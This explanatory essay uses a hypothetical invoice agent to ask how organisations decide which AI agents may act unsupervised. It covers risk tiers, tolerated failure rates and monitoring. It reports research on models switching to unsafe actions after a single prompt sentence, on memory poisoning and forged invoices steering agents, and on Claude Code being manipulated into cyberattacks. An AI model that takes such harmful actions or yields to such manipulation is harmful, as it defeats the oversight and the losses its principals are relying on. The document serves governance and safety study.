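# Deciding which AI systems and agents may act without supervision

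## What is being decided, and about which system

An AI agent is a model, today usually a large language model, that has tools and can take several steps towards a goal. It can open a mailbox, query a database or submit a form itself, whereas a chatbot produces text for a person to read. Organisations that build or use agents have to decide which of these actions need a person's approval first. Employers and governments have long made similar decisions about people, vetting them before letting them sign cheques or hold the keys to a building. It is an open question how much of this practice applies to software that a company can copy a thousand times and replace overnight.

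A hypothetical company processes 200,000 invoices a year, about 800 each working day. It has an agent that reads incoming invoices, and is deciding whether the agent may draft ledger entries, pay invoices, and change suppliers' bank details without a person approving each step. A wrong draft stays in the ledger until someone corrects it, whereas a wrong payment has already left the account. A wrong bank detail diverts every later payment to that supplier until somebody notices, so the company will tolerate far fewer errors in bank details than in drafts.

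### Unsupervised access

Unsupervised access means permission to act without a person approving each action beforehand. A company that lets an agent make payments this way may still log every payment and have a clerk check a sample on Fridays.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can require a very able agent to ask before each step, or let a weak one run alone on a narrow job. Unsupervised access corresponds roughly to the observer level, but the paper also counts another AI agent as a possible user. An invoice agent whose payments are approved by a second agent would therefore have an "approver" on this scale, even though its access is unsupervised because no person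 approves the payments.

They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent with few tools has less agency. One that can call only a calculator may run unsupervised all day and do little damage. Permission to act alone therefore means little without a list of what the agent can access.

Deciding whether an agent may act without supervision is different from deciding whether to release a model to the public. A developer's release decision depends largely on what strangers might do with the model, while the invoice company is asking what an agent would do with the company's own money. A user's right to use a model is also separate from the model's authority to act. A clerk with an account may ask the model questions, but this doesn't give the model authority to pay anyone.

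Companies can also let agents act unsupervised without quite deciding to. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with developers. One was HubSpot's Breeze, a platform businesses use to build agents from templates. Actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically when data changes can run in the background without approval. Someone who sets up such a trigger to save time has in effect decided to let the agent act without supervision.

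### Capability and disposition

Capability is what a system can do when it tries. Disposition, which most papers call "propensity", is what it tends to do when it has the choice. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to teach someone to make a bioweapon but refrains. For the invoice agent, matching an invoice to a purchase order is a capability. What it does when an invoice has no purchase order and the supplier threatens to stop deliveries, late on the last day of the month, depends on its disposition.

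The company needs to know about both because either can fail without the other. A cautious agent will still overpay if it misreads decimal points, and an agent that reads perfectly may still pay the doubtful invoice to clear its queue. Lack of capability can also be a safeguard, since an agent that cannot operate the bank's website cannot misuse it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young expect that safeguard to weaken as systems improve.

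The two differ as quantities as well. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula in the theory of testing, in which the chance of success at a task rises with ability:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's capability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the steepness of the rise around $b$, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. In this formula more capability never hurts. For a disposition they replace the single threshold with a band that runs from $b_l$ to $b_u$:

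$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

The constant $A$ scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the band, and $\theta$ now stands for the strength of the disposition. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the first one. Caution in the invoice agent follows this hill-shaped curve. The agent pays forged invoices if its caution is below the band, and if its caution is above the band it refers everything to a clerk, so the company gains nothing from using it.

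In their experiments on six families of models, dispositions estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks held out from it, and capability and disposition together predicted better than either alone. The tests were not much like accounts payable work. The researchers used multiple-choice questions to measure a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and the habit of answering questions one knows nothing about. They made the questions easy so that skill would not affect the results. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which extends the list of dispositions, describes how a tester can use system prompts (standing instructions given to a model before any task) to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3. If a paragraph of instructions can do that, a disposition depends on the instructions as well as the trained network, which matters to a company deciding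 on access.

Developers have begun to cover disposition in their own risk assessments, though only thinly so far. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) argues that risk assessment is more reliable with both kinds of evidence, but it reports only one assessment of disposition, which measures how often the model's answers contradict what it has learned.

### Model, configuration, instance

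A company that says it has approved "the agent" could mean a model, a configuration or an instance. A model is a trained network, identified by its version and its weights (the numbers set by training). A configuration is a model together with its instructions, tools, credentials and memory settings. An instance is one running copy of a configuration, with its own task and the context it has accumulated. The same distinctions arise when someone copies an agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an article on legal liability, points out that the copier must choose whether to copy the weights alone, the weights with the system prompt, or the entire conversation so far.

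Approving models rather than individual agents would save work. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so thorough review of a handful of models would cover most of the market. But it would leave out everything that the company building an agent adds to the model. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents, treats an agent's safety as a property of the model, the control software around it and the environment together.

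Approving a configuration covers the company's additions but not what an instance picks up while running. Approving an instance covers the most but is the least practical. Nobody can test an instance before it exists, and if the company starts a new one for every invoice, approving instances amounts to approving invoices one at a time, which is the work it wanted to avoid.

### Identical weights, different instructions and tools

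If the company ran one model in two configurations, approving the model would cover both. One configuration can read the ledger and has instructions to flag anything odd. The other has bank credentials and instructions to clear the queue by the end of the month.

*History Anchors* (2026) measured how much one line of instructions can change what a model does. It gave models 100 scenarios in which three harmful steps had already happened, each with four possible next actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never picked an unsafe action with a neutral system prompt, but they did so in 91% to 98% of scenarios with one added sentence asking them to stay consistent with the earlier behaviour.

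The results also depended on the model's weights. The sentence changed Claude Haiku 4.5's result by only 14 percentage points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose unsafely in 76% of scenarios even under the neutral prompt. Evidence about a model can therefore be enough to reject it, but it is a poor basis for approval, because the four models with perfect scores were the ones whose results a single sentence reversed.

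These were choices from a list of options, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that answers about described situations are a weak guide to what an agent does. An agent receives a long, untidy stream of inputs instead of a short description. It acts in many small steps, gets feedback after each, and works through software that prompts it to plan and remember. They cite studies in which models that refused harmful requests in chat often carried out the same requests as agents. In another study they cite, standard safety training on a misaligned model restored good conduct in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Capability can also change, as in one study where a simple planning scaffold raised success at an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. They call the evidence on safety preliminary, and nobody yet knows how large the gap between chat and agentic behavior is in general.

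It is also hard to tell which part of a system causes a measured effect. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares six models answering directly and through three kinds of control software. It warns that each kind brings its own internal prompts, so any measured effect must be attributed to the whole package. A company can tolerate this limitation because it will run the whole package.

### An instance with weeks of memory

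Suppose a company runs two instances of one approved configuration. One started this morning. The other has processed invoices for six weeks and kept notes, including one that a certain supplier's purchase orders always arrive late and that clerks let the invoices through. The two may treat tomorrow's invoice from that supplier differently, and only the instance started this morning resembles what the company tested.

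A plain language model keeps nothing between sessions, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young observe, while the state of an agent with memory depends on what happened earlier. They cite research in which models made more mistakes once their own earlier responses contained errors. Attackers can also exploit memory. *Boiling the Frog* describes how poisoned entries in an agent's knowledge base can steer its later behaviour. An invoice agent regularly reads text written by outsiders, so a fraudster might need only a well-worded remittance note to manipulate it.

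In the neutral condition of *History Anchors*, three harmful steps in the record did not by themselves push the four flagship models into an unsafe choice, which is some evidence the other way. However, three steps is a much shorter history than six weeks of work, and the models were given that history rather than producing it themselves.

The company has a fairly simple remedy, because memory settings are part of the configuration. It can wipe the memory after each batch, which makes the instances interchangeable again but discards what they learned about suppliers. Or it can let memory build up and give the long-lived instance its own checks.

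### One approved agent that starts a hundred others

On a busy day, the approved agent starts a hundred others to help with its queue. Products already offer this. The developer of Kimi K2.5, quoted by Arbel and colleagues, advertises swarms of up to 100 sub-agents.

If the hundred helper agents are copies of the approved configuration, the approval seems to cover them, but its limits may no longer be adequate. A daily payment cap set per agent now allows a hundred times as much in total, and copies of one model may all be fooled by the same forged invoice. If the parent agent wrote new instructions for its helpers or picked a cheaper model for them, nobody has reviewed their configurations.

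Arbel and colleagues regard how to count the agents in a swarm as an unsolved problem, and propose using credentials to avoid it. In their imagined example, a managing agent holds a master key and issues each helper a narrower token. One helper may inspect network settings but not change them, and another may authorise purchases of up to $100. A bank then checks only whether the token covers the action. The proposal is part of a larger scheme for a new legal entity run by AI systems, but the tokens would work without it. The invoice company could attach one payment cap to the parent's credential and make all the helpers draw on it.

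Tokens restrict what each helper can do, but the hundred helpers can still carry out a harmful task together if it is split into parts that each look innocent. Somebody therefore has to be able to trace those parts back to the parent.

Together, these cases support approving the configuration, provided the approval also specifies how much memory an instance may accumulate and whether it may start other instances, how many, and with which permissions. If the configuration or any of these limits changes, the approval has to be reconsidered.

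### What an identifier would have to record

An approval to act without supervision must identify the system it covers. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose agent IDs, which would give each instance of an agent a unique identifier and attach information about it. They compare the identifier to the process number an operating system uses to track a running program. The attached information could include certificates, which are claims about the agent that a developer, deployer or auditor makes and others can verify. It could also link the agent to a person or company that is accountable for it.

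Their proposal builds on earlier work. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had already suggested an "agent card" that could hold information about the instance or about the system underneath it, and Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, worked out what to do when someone copies or merges instances. They treat every branch as a new instance and suggest that its ID point back to its ancestors, because an incident in the parent's history may bear on the copy. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) adds a cryptographic hash of the model's parameters, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. Assembled for the invoice agent, the record would look something like this:

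| Entry | What it pins down for the invoice agent | Where the idea appears |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights, software version | Which model is running | *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* |
| System prompt and external memory | What it has instructions to do, and what it has retained | *IDs for AI Systems* |
| Tools within reach | Ledger, payment system, supplier file | *Infrastructure for AI Agents* |
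| Authorised level of autonomy | Which of the three actions need no approval | *Infrastructure for AI Agents* |
| Parent and descendant instances | Which agent started it, and which it has started | *IDs for AI Systems* |
| Earlier incidents | Known failures of this instance or its relatives | *IDs for AI Systems* |
| Responsible person or company | Who answers for a wrong payment | *Infrastructure for AI Agents* |

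The record is useful only if it is genuine. The 2024 paper lists four conditions for relying on an ID: nobody altered it in transit, its stated author wrote it, it belongs to the instance presenting it, and the reader has reason to trust the author. Current practice falls well short of this. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of 30 agents publish stable technical identifiers that websites can use to recognise them, and only one, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically. The problem is easier inside a single company, because the company issues the IDs and controls the systems that check them, but some entries still depend on what the company can see.

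### Who decides, and what they can inspect

A developer that wants its own staff to use an agent has the most information about it. It holds the weights and the training records, can compute the hash, and can run any version in any configuration as often as it likes. But it still cannot determine the agent's dispositions by inspecting the weights. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young judge that models' internals are not yet understood well enough for rigorous safety evaluation, so the developer, like everyone else, has to rely on observing the agent's behaviour.

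The invoice company bought its agent, so it sees a different part of the system. It knows its own instructions, credentials and suppliers better than any vendor could. It cannot inspect the weights, so it has to rely on what the vendor tells it for the first line of the record. Some platforms, such as Breeze, even select the model automatically. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product of platform and customer, in which neither can fully see what the other contributed.

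Published documents fill little of the gap. Of the index's 240 entries on safety, evaluation and impact, 135 had no public information, and platforms for business workflows had the largest share missing, at 66%. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and only four agents had a system card (a developer's published account of tests and risks) that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it. Developers may have run tests they did not publish, and a large customer may get more information under a confidentiality agreement. But the company should expect to produce much of the evidence about its own configuration.

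A government agency that buys an agent starts from much the same position, though it may have more leverage because it can make documentation a condition of purchase. Chan and colleagues expect strong demand for certificates in government and in regulated fields such as health, where software often has to meet quality standards already. If the agency's work is secret, the vendor in turn will know little about how the product is used. A certificate can only report what someone is able to measure, and Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet give useful bounds on whether an agent will ever break a safety constraint. They also cite TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

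## Setting the tiers of access

Testing costs money, and an agent that only drafts ledger entries needs less testing than one that can change bank details. Tiers group kinds of access by the harm a failure could do, and each tier has its own requirements for evidence. If the company sets the tiers before it looks at any particular product, it is less likely to relax the requirements later for an agent it has already paid for.

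### From a list of actions to a set of tiers

The company begins by listing everything the agent's credentials allow, which is often more than anyone intends the agent to do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common form for banks to describe their agents, with a ready-made list of twelve classes of action. The list runs from reading and analysing, through drafting, writing to internal records and contacting outsiders, to moving funds, filing with regulators, changing access rights and starting other agents. The paper orders the classes mainly by how hard each is to undo. Banks would also list prohibited classes beside the permitted ones, so that a tester can check whether the credentials allow anything they shouldn't.

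An action's class alone doesn't determine how dangerous it is. Changing a supplier's bank details would most naturally count as writing to an internal record, which Hsu and colleagues grade as reversible. It is reversible in a narrow sense, because a clerk can restore the old account number, but that doesn't recover the payments sent to the wrong account in the meantime.

The name of a tool is also too coarse a basis for setting a tier. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a paper on when agents built on small models should hand over a step, assigns risk to each call together with its arguments. Deleting a few filtered records and deleting all of them use the same tool but fall into different tiers. For the invoice agent, the list should have separate entries for paying $80 to a supplier the company has used for ten years and paying $90,000 to an account added yesterday.

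For each action, the company then estimates how much one failure would cost, whether anyone could undo it, how soon somebody would notice, and how far the damage would spread. Published schemes use similar criteria. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) ranks agents by autonomy, reversibility and "blast radius", meaning how much a failure can affect. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including data sensitivity, memory and control over other agents. It does not score speed of detection, although that largely determines the loss when bank details are involved.

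With invented figures, the result for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Action | Harm of one failure | Can the company undo it? | When would somebody notice? | Reach | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a ledger entry | $50 | Yes | At the monthly reconciliation | One entry | The company's own tests on past invoices |
| Pay an invoice | $5,000 | Only if the recipient returns the money | When the supplier or the bank statement shows a discrepancy | One payment | The company's own tests of the exact configuration, with forged invoices among them |
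| Change bank details | $500,000 | The record yes, the diverted payments no | When the supplier asks where its money is | Every later payment to that supplier | Tests by an independent assessor, and a check that doesn't depend on the agent |

Averaging the scores would be a mistake, because several harmless qualities could offset one dangerous one. Liu and colleagues put a system in the top tier if any single dimension scores 3. In their example, a decision-support tool averages 1.42, below their threshold for medium risk, but goes in the top tier because it reads regulated data.

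Their scheme is less helpful for the invoice agent. They admit that scoring is subjective, and their own example gives agents that execute purchases and payments a 1 for authority and a 1 for reversibility, although their rubric assigns a 3 to full authority to execute transactions. Those scores make such agents medium risk, while the rubric as worded would put an agent that pays invoices on its own in the top tier. The scheme also puts every agent at the observer level in the top tier, whatever it does, so a company would get the same answer for unsupervised drafting as for unsupervised payment.

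The last column of the table is based on three levels of evidence distinguished by Hsu and colleagues. At the lowest level, the institution compiles its documents and settings into a profile but runs no tests. At the next, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs the tests. Hsu and colleagues leave it to the firm or its regulator to decide which agents need which level, but they insist that a failed safety requirement blocks the profile, however good the average performance. The framework is still a proposal, which they circulated for comment in September 2026.

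Other schemes attach controls, rather than evidence, to each tier. In Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries*, a training unit on software agents, formatting changes run automatically, updates to third-party code need automated checks, and releases to live systems need named reviewers. The unit recommends full automation only where failures are reversible. Under that rule, no agent could pay an invoice alone, which is stricter than some existing practice. Hsu and colleagues cite card-fraud systems that approve or decline purchases within milliseconds, under preset rules and without supervision. A company that wants to allow some irreversible actions needs to know how often they go wrong, which controls don't measure.

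### Five levels of autonomy

An accounts clerk working with an AI agent could have any of the five user roles that Feng and colleagues describe. As an operator, the clerk plans the work and calls on the agent for single jobs, such as suggesting an account code. As a collaborator, the clerk divides the queue with the agent and can take over any invoice halfway through. When the clerk is a consultant, the agent plans and does the work but asks the clerk for preferences and knowledge it lacks. The clerk can comment and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly. As an approver, the clerk deals with the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires consent. As an observer, the clerk can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

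These levels describe how much the clerk is involved, which reveals little about how much harm a mistake would do. Hsu and colleagues compare a fully autonomous agent that can only read with an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The autonomous agent is less risky based on its actions alone, though sensitive data could change that. In a related example from Feng and colleagues, one agent can earn revenue alone and another fails without a user's approval. The two carry similar risks if approval is a simple click.

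Reviewers may also approve an agent's proposals without checking them. A clerk who approved 800 invoices in an eight-hour day without breaks would have 36 seconds for each. Hsu and colleagues would therefore classify an agent by its approval log instead of its settings. They look at how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and suggest inserting harmless but wrong proposals to see whether reviewers catch them. If the clerk accepts everything by reflex, the agent moves up a tier of autonomy, even though its settings still require approval.

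More autonomy can mean less risk. Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent that stops in a tested safe state may be safer than one that relies on a bored human to step in. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that people may introduce errors when the material is too complex for them to follow. Neither group measures how often these problems occur.

The five levels are a conceptual scheme, which Feng and colleagues support with a worked example. To measure an agent's level, they propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a tester first lets the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then adds more human involvement each round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least involvement needed to reach that rate determines the level. They outline this procedure and third-party certificates based on it, but report no trial of either. Even if the procedure works, it would measure how much help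 an agent needs, not how serious its errors are. An agent that handled 95% of invoices alone could count as fully autonomous at a 95% threshold, whether its errors on the other 5% were typing mistakes or payments to criminals.

### The World Economic Forum's authorisation model

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes a written authorisation for each deployment, called an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. An agent that works in two departments may need two profiles, because its tools and data differ. The profile has seven sections:

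- the agent's identity and purpose
- the workflow, systems and data around it
- its authority
- the controls that enforce its limits
- the evidence for release
- monitoring, incidents and changes
- the people who sign off, and when they review the decision

The company sets the tiers mainly in the section on authority, where it sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. It also keeps a register of consequential events, which records why each one matters, whether it is reversible, what checkpoint it must pass, who approves it and where a doubtful case goes. The invoice company might permit drafts, make payments conditional on their size, and prohibit changes to bank details.

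The other sections tie those decisions to requirements a company can check. Every limit on authority needs a technical control that enforces it, and no critical limit may depend only on supervision by another AI system. A helper agent may use only the permissions that it and the agent that called it both have, so an agent cannot pass on authority it doesn't have. The risk tier determines the level of assurance, which determines the tests and thresholds for release. Before the agent goes live, the company has to meet these requirements first on paper and then in a realistic test environment.

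The playbook draws on working-group meetings, workshops and interviews, which are reasonable evidence that practitioners recognise the problems it addresses. It reports no trial comparing companies that used the profile with companies that didn't, and it describes the model as an early contribution that will need revision. It also relies on each company's existing risk categories to define the tiers, so the invoice company could complete all seven sections and still not know whether one wrong payment in 1,000 is acceptable.

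### Pass marks that rise with autonomy

A proposal from June 2026 goes further towards numbers. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define four levels of autonomy. An agent may suggest actions, plan them, execute them within bounds while referring uncertain cases to a person, or operate alone and report afterwards. They require that a higher level always means more test scenarios and a higher pass mark:

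$$\Lambda_j > \Lambda_i \;\Rightarrow\; |S(\Lambda_j)| > |S(\Lambda_i)| \;\text{ and }\; \theta(\Lambda_j) > \theta(\Lambda_i)$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the level of autonomy, $|S|$ the number of scenarios and $\theta$ the share the agent must pass. Tuan and Sanyal cite the aviation software standard DO-178C, which has five levels of rigour, as a precedent. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) also uses graded certification in aviation and cars as a model for agents.

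Tuan and Sanyal state the rule as an axiom, so they offer no evidence that it prevents failures. They also don't give a pass mark for each level. Their software approves an agent that passes 95% of its scenarios, rejects one that passes fewer than 80%, and sends anything in between to a person. They call these thresholds illustrative and have not calibrated them against real incidents. They report that no agent in their pilot reached 95%.

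The researchers did test ways of writing the scenarios. They gave a language model a structured description of an industry's rules and compared the resulting test suites with those from three simpler methods, using 1,800 scenarios in all. The structured method covered 48% of a checklist of 125 regulatory requirements. A method based on invented user personas covered 33%, and that difference held up with two other models. Plain prompting covered 41% and prompting with retrieved text 45%, but neither differed from the structured method by a statistically reliable amount. When the researchers planted 25 faults in agents, the structured suites caught 40% of them, the lowest share of the four methods.

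So an agent could pass every scenario in an average suite while more than half of the listed requirements went untested. The positive result also warrants caution because the first author founded the company that develops the platform, as the paper discloses, and designed both the structured description and the checklist.

A pass mark also counts all failures equally, so a missed sanctions match counts the same as a badly formatted address. Tuan and Sanyal describe a screening agent at a Vietnamese bank that handled 27 customer cases correctly but missed two matches on a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. And since the pass mark rises with an agent's autonomy instead of the harm it could do, an agent that drafts ledger entries alone would face a harder test than one that pays invoices a clerk approves reflexively.

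### How often the agent may fail

The company can derive its own pass marks from the loss it is willing to bear. Suppose the agent performs $N$ tasks a year, fails at each with probability $p$, and causes harm $H$ whenever it fails. Its expected yearly loss is $N \times p \times H$. If the company tolerates a yearly loss of $L$, then

$$p \le \frac{L}{N \times H}$$

In words, the tolerated failure rate is the tolerated yearly loss divided by the number of tasks a year times the harm per failure. With 200,000 invoices and a tolerated loss of $10,000, the company can afford an expected loss of five cents per invoice. Dividing five cents by the harm of each kind of failure gives the tolerated rates:

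| Action | Harm per failure | Tolerated failure rate | Expected failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a ledger entry | $50 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 |
| Pay an invoice, with harm capped at $500 | $500 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| Pay an invoice, no cap | $5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 |
| Change bank details | $500,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.02, or one in 50 years |

For the same agent on the same model, the strictest requirement is 10,000 times as demanding as the loosest. A 95% pass mark falls far short of every requirement. It would allow 10,000 failures a year if the agent failed as often on real invoices as on the test, though test scenarios are usually harder than ordinary work.

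The payment cap allows ten times as many failures for the same loss, although it doesn't make the agent more reliable. This is often cheaper than finding an agent that fails a tenth as often, but a clerk has to handle the larger invoices. The bank or payment system should enforce the cap, since an agent that can raise its own limit effectively has none. The company also needs a limit on total payments, because ten payments of $500 to the same fraudster cost as much as one of $5,000.

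Faster detection has a similar effect. If a daily report to the suppliers concerned cut the number of diverted payments by 90%, the harm of a wrong bank detail would fall to about $50,000 and the tolerated rate would rise to 1 in a million.

The table gives each action the full $10,000. If that sum has to cover drafting, payment and bank details together, the company must divide it, and each rate becomes stricter. The table also counts every invoice as an occasion for changing bank details, because any invoice might carry a forged notice of a new account. Counting only formal requests for a change would allow a higher rate per request, but the company would still tolerate only one failure in 50 years. The company takes 50 years to process ten million invoices, so it can't confirm the strictest rate by watching the agent.

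### Where the formula breaks down

Some harms cannot sensibly be given a monetary value. An agent might send employees' medical records to a supplier or sign a false declaration to a regulator. The company could estimate the fine, but the employees bear much of the harm and never agreed to the company's tolerance for it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping such cases out of risk scoring. A fixed rule might forbid sending personal data outside the organisation without explicit approval, however small the estimated failure rate, and the score would then determine only how much scrutiny the remaining actions need.

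The company needs a second limit, set at the largest loss it could survive, because an average does not show how large a single loss could be. An expected loss of $10,000 a year could mean 200 drafting errors of $50, which the company would hardly notice, or a 2% chance each year of losing $500,000, which would bankrupt a company with $300,000 in reserve. For harm that is both irreversible and above this second limit, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* argues that detection and recovery are not enough. It proposes either withholding the permission from the agent entirely or sending the action through a separate route with its own authorisation. In the invoice company, a clerk could confirm each change of bank details by phoning the supplier on a number already on file.

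Failures may also come in clusters. An agent that makes no wrong payments for nine years and then 20 in one afternoon of the tenth has averaged the tolerated two a year, but it still loses $100,000 that afternoon. Such clusters are plausible because, as the World Economic Forum warns, a weakness in a shared model can spread through all the agents built on it. Fraud makes the estimate even less stable, because a criminal who finds an invoice that works will send more of them.

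The hardest problem to handle is that small permissions can become dangerous together. Suppose an agent may add a supplier, create a purchase order and pay invoices of up to $500. Together, these permissions let it repeatedly pay a supplier that doesn't exist, against orders it wrote itself. Accountants divide these duties among several employees for this reason. Hsu and colleagues describe a similar problem among agents, where one retrieves data, another builds a transaction and a third submits it, so the group can do something that no member is allowed to do alone.

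Some scoring schemes would miss this. Liu and colleagues give a group of agents the highest tier of any member, which fails when every member is low-risk on its own. *Recursive Governance* (2026) uses a weighted score:

$$R = 0.6\,(I \times A) + 0.4\,T$$

The product of impact $I$ and autonomy $A$ can reach 50, but the tool score $T$ is capped at 20. Tools therefore add at most 8 points, while an agent needs 15.2 to leave the lowest-risk tier. The cap is sensible for the paper's example, an agent with 60 read-only tools, which would rank near the top without it. But the tool score is a sum of weighted counts, so it can't show that three particular permissions together let an agent carry out a complete fraud. The company has to score sets of permissions as well as single ones, by working out the worst thing an agent holding all of them could do.

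### Tiers by action or by capability

All of these tiers depend on what the agent is allowed to do. The main alternative is to base them on what the model can do. Feng and colleagues observed in 2025 that safety frameworks from Anthropic and Google DeepMind used a model's ability to complete certain multi-step tasks autonomously as a risk threshold. This approach suits a developer, which can't list the actions of every future customer's agent but can test a model before anyone builds on it.

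Another, more general reason is that a list of actions covers only the uses somebody thought of, and a more capable model may find others. Liu and colleagues describe an incident, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated the coding assistant Claude Code into attacking about 30 targets. The agent carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself. Reading files and running commands are ordinary permissions for a coding assistant, and a much weaker model with the same permissions would probably have achieved far less.

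For the invoice company, though, a model's capability is a poor guide to the size of the loss. A tier based on the model would treat an agent with bank credentials the same as one without them. A more capable model may also misread fewer invoices but do more damage if manipulated. If tiers are based on actions instead, the company can enforce them through the credentials and payment limits it already controls. They also still apply when the company changes models, since a wrong payment costs the same whichever model makes it.

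For a company in this position, the stronger case is for setting tiers by action and using capability to decide when to review them. A wrong payment still does $5,000 of harm under a new model, but the new model may be able to exploit combinations of permissions that the old one could not. Hsu and colleagues treat a change of model as grounds for voiding the existing profile if it could alter tested behaviour. The invoice company would then keep its tolerated rates, recheck what the agent could do with its permissions, and ask for fresh evidence that the new configuration meets those rates.

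## Where screening a system differs from vetting a person

The company has worked out how often its agent may fail, and now needs evidence about whether the agent will stay within that limit. Governments have a similar problem when they fill sensitive posts. They rely heavily on a candidate's past, which an AI agent mostly doesn't have.

### How governments vet people

In the United States, almost everyone who needs access to classified information, or who could harm national security from their post, must meet the same criteria, set out in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The Director of National Intelligence issued them as Security Executive Agent, the official who sets the rules for clearances. The guidelines cover 13 subjects, including allegiance, foreign contacts, finances, drug use, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. For each, they list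 facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. Nine further factors help an adjudicator decide how much misconduct matters, including how recent it was, the person's age at the time, the motive and how likely it is to happen again.

The adjudicator considers all reliable information about the candidate, good and bad, and reaches one overall judgement without using a pass mark. This is called the whole-person concept. A single serious fact or a pattern of smaller ones can be enough for a refusal, and any remaining doubt counts against the candidate. The adjudicator can also recommend access with a warning or with safeguards against a specific risk.

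Vetting a person relies on applicants to describe their own background, so lying about it is a serious matter in itself. Vetters also look mainly for bad signs because, according to the guidelines, there is no positive test for allegiance. A clean record is therefore much weaker evidence for a model released last week than for an applicant with 30 clean years, because the model has had hardly any chances to produce a bad sign.

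Checks continue after the appointment. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs automated searches of criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records for as long as a person holds a clearance. When a search produces an alert, staff first assess whether it is valid and investigators then gather the facts, according to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*. The agency may then help the person resolve the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance. The FBI also reports changes to a person's criminal record in real time, through a service that DCSA is extending to more contractors (DCSA, 2026).

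*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) divides personnel security into three parts. Pre-trust measures, such as vetting, come before an organisation gives someone access. In-trust measures, such as monitoring and confidential reporting channels, apply afterwards. Foundations, such as governance and workplace culture, support both. Martin is a former head of the British government's protective-security agency, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute.

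### How well vetting predicts harm

Martin and Mercer define an insider as someone who betrays an organisation's trust by using legitimate access in potentially harmful ways. They point out that most known insiders turn after joining, so a check at appointment often comes too early to catch them.

*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people convicted of taking material from the US Defense Department without authorisation. At least 53 held a clearance when they began. Nine had sought a particular job in order to take material, and the researchers found no evidence of such a plan for the other 74. These figures don't show that vetting is useless, because they leave out everyone it turned away, and planned infiltration may be rare among convicted insiders partly because screening prevents it.

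Some of the standard warning signs were weak. Money was the most common motive, with 40 cases, but only 21 offenders had shown behaviour covered by the guideline on finances. Jaros and colleagues conclude that the motive was greed rather than debt. All 83 matched the guideline on handling protected information, but by the time someone breaks those rules, the theft has usually begun. Other people were a better source of warning. In 32 cases somebody noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and 21 offenders had talked about what they were doing to someone who wasn't involved.

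The study had no comparison group of honest employees, so it can't show how many of them have the same traits. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening to Prevent Insider Attacks*, reviewed the research on personality and interviewed nine specialists. They found solid evidence that traits such as narcissism are related to insider attacks. But only a small minority of people with these traits ever attack, applicants tend to misrepresent themselves, and a person's risk changes over time. They judged it premature to screen every applicant to the Defense Department and recommended starting with the riskiest posts.

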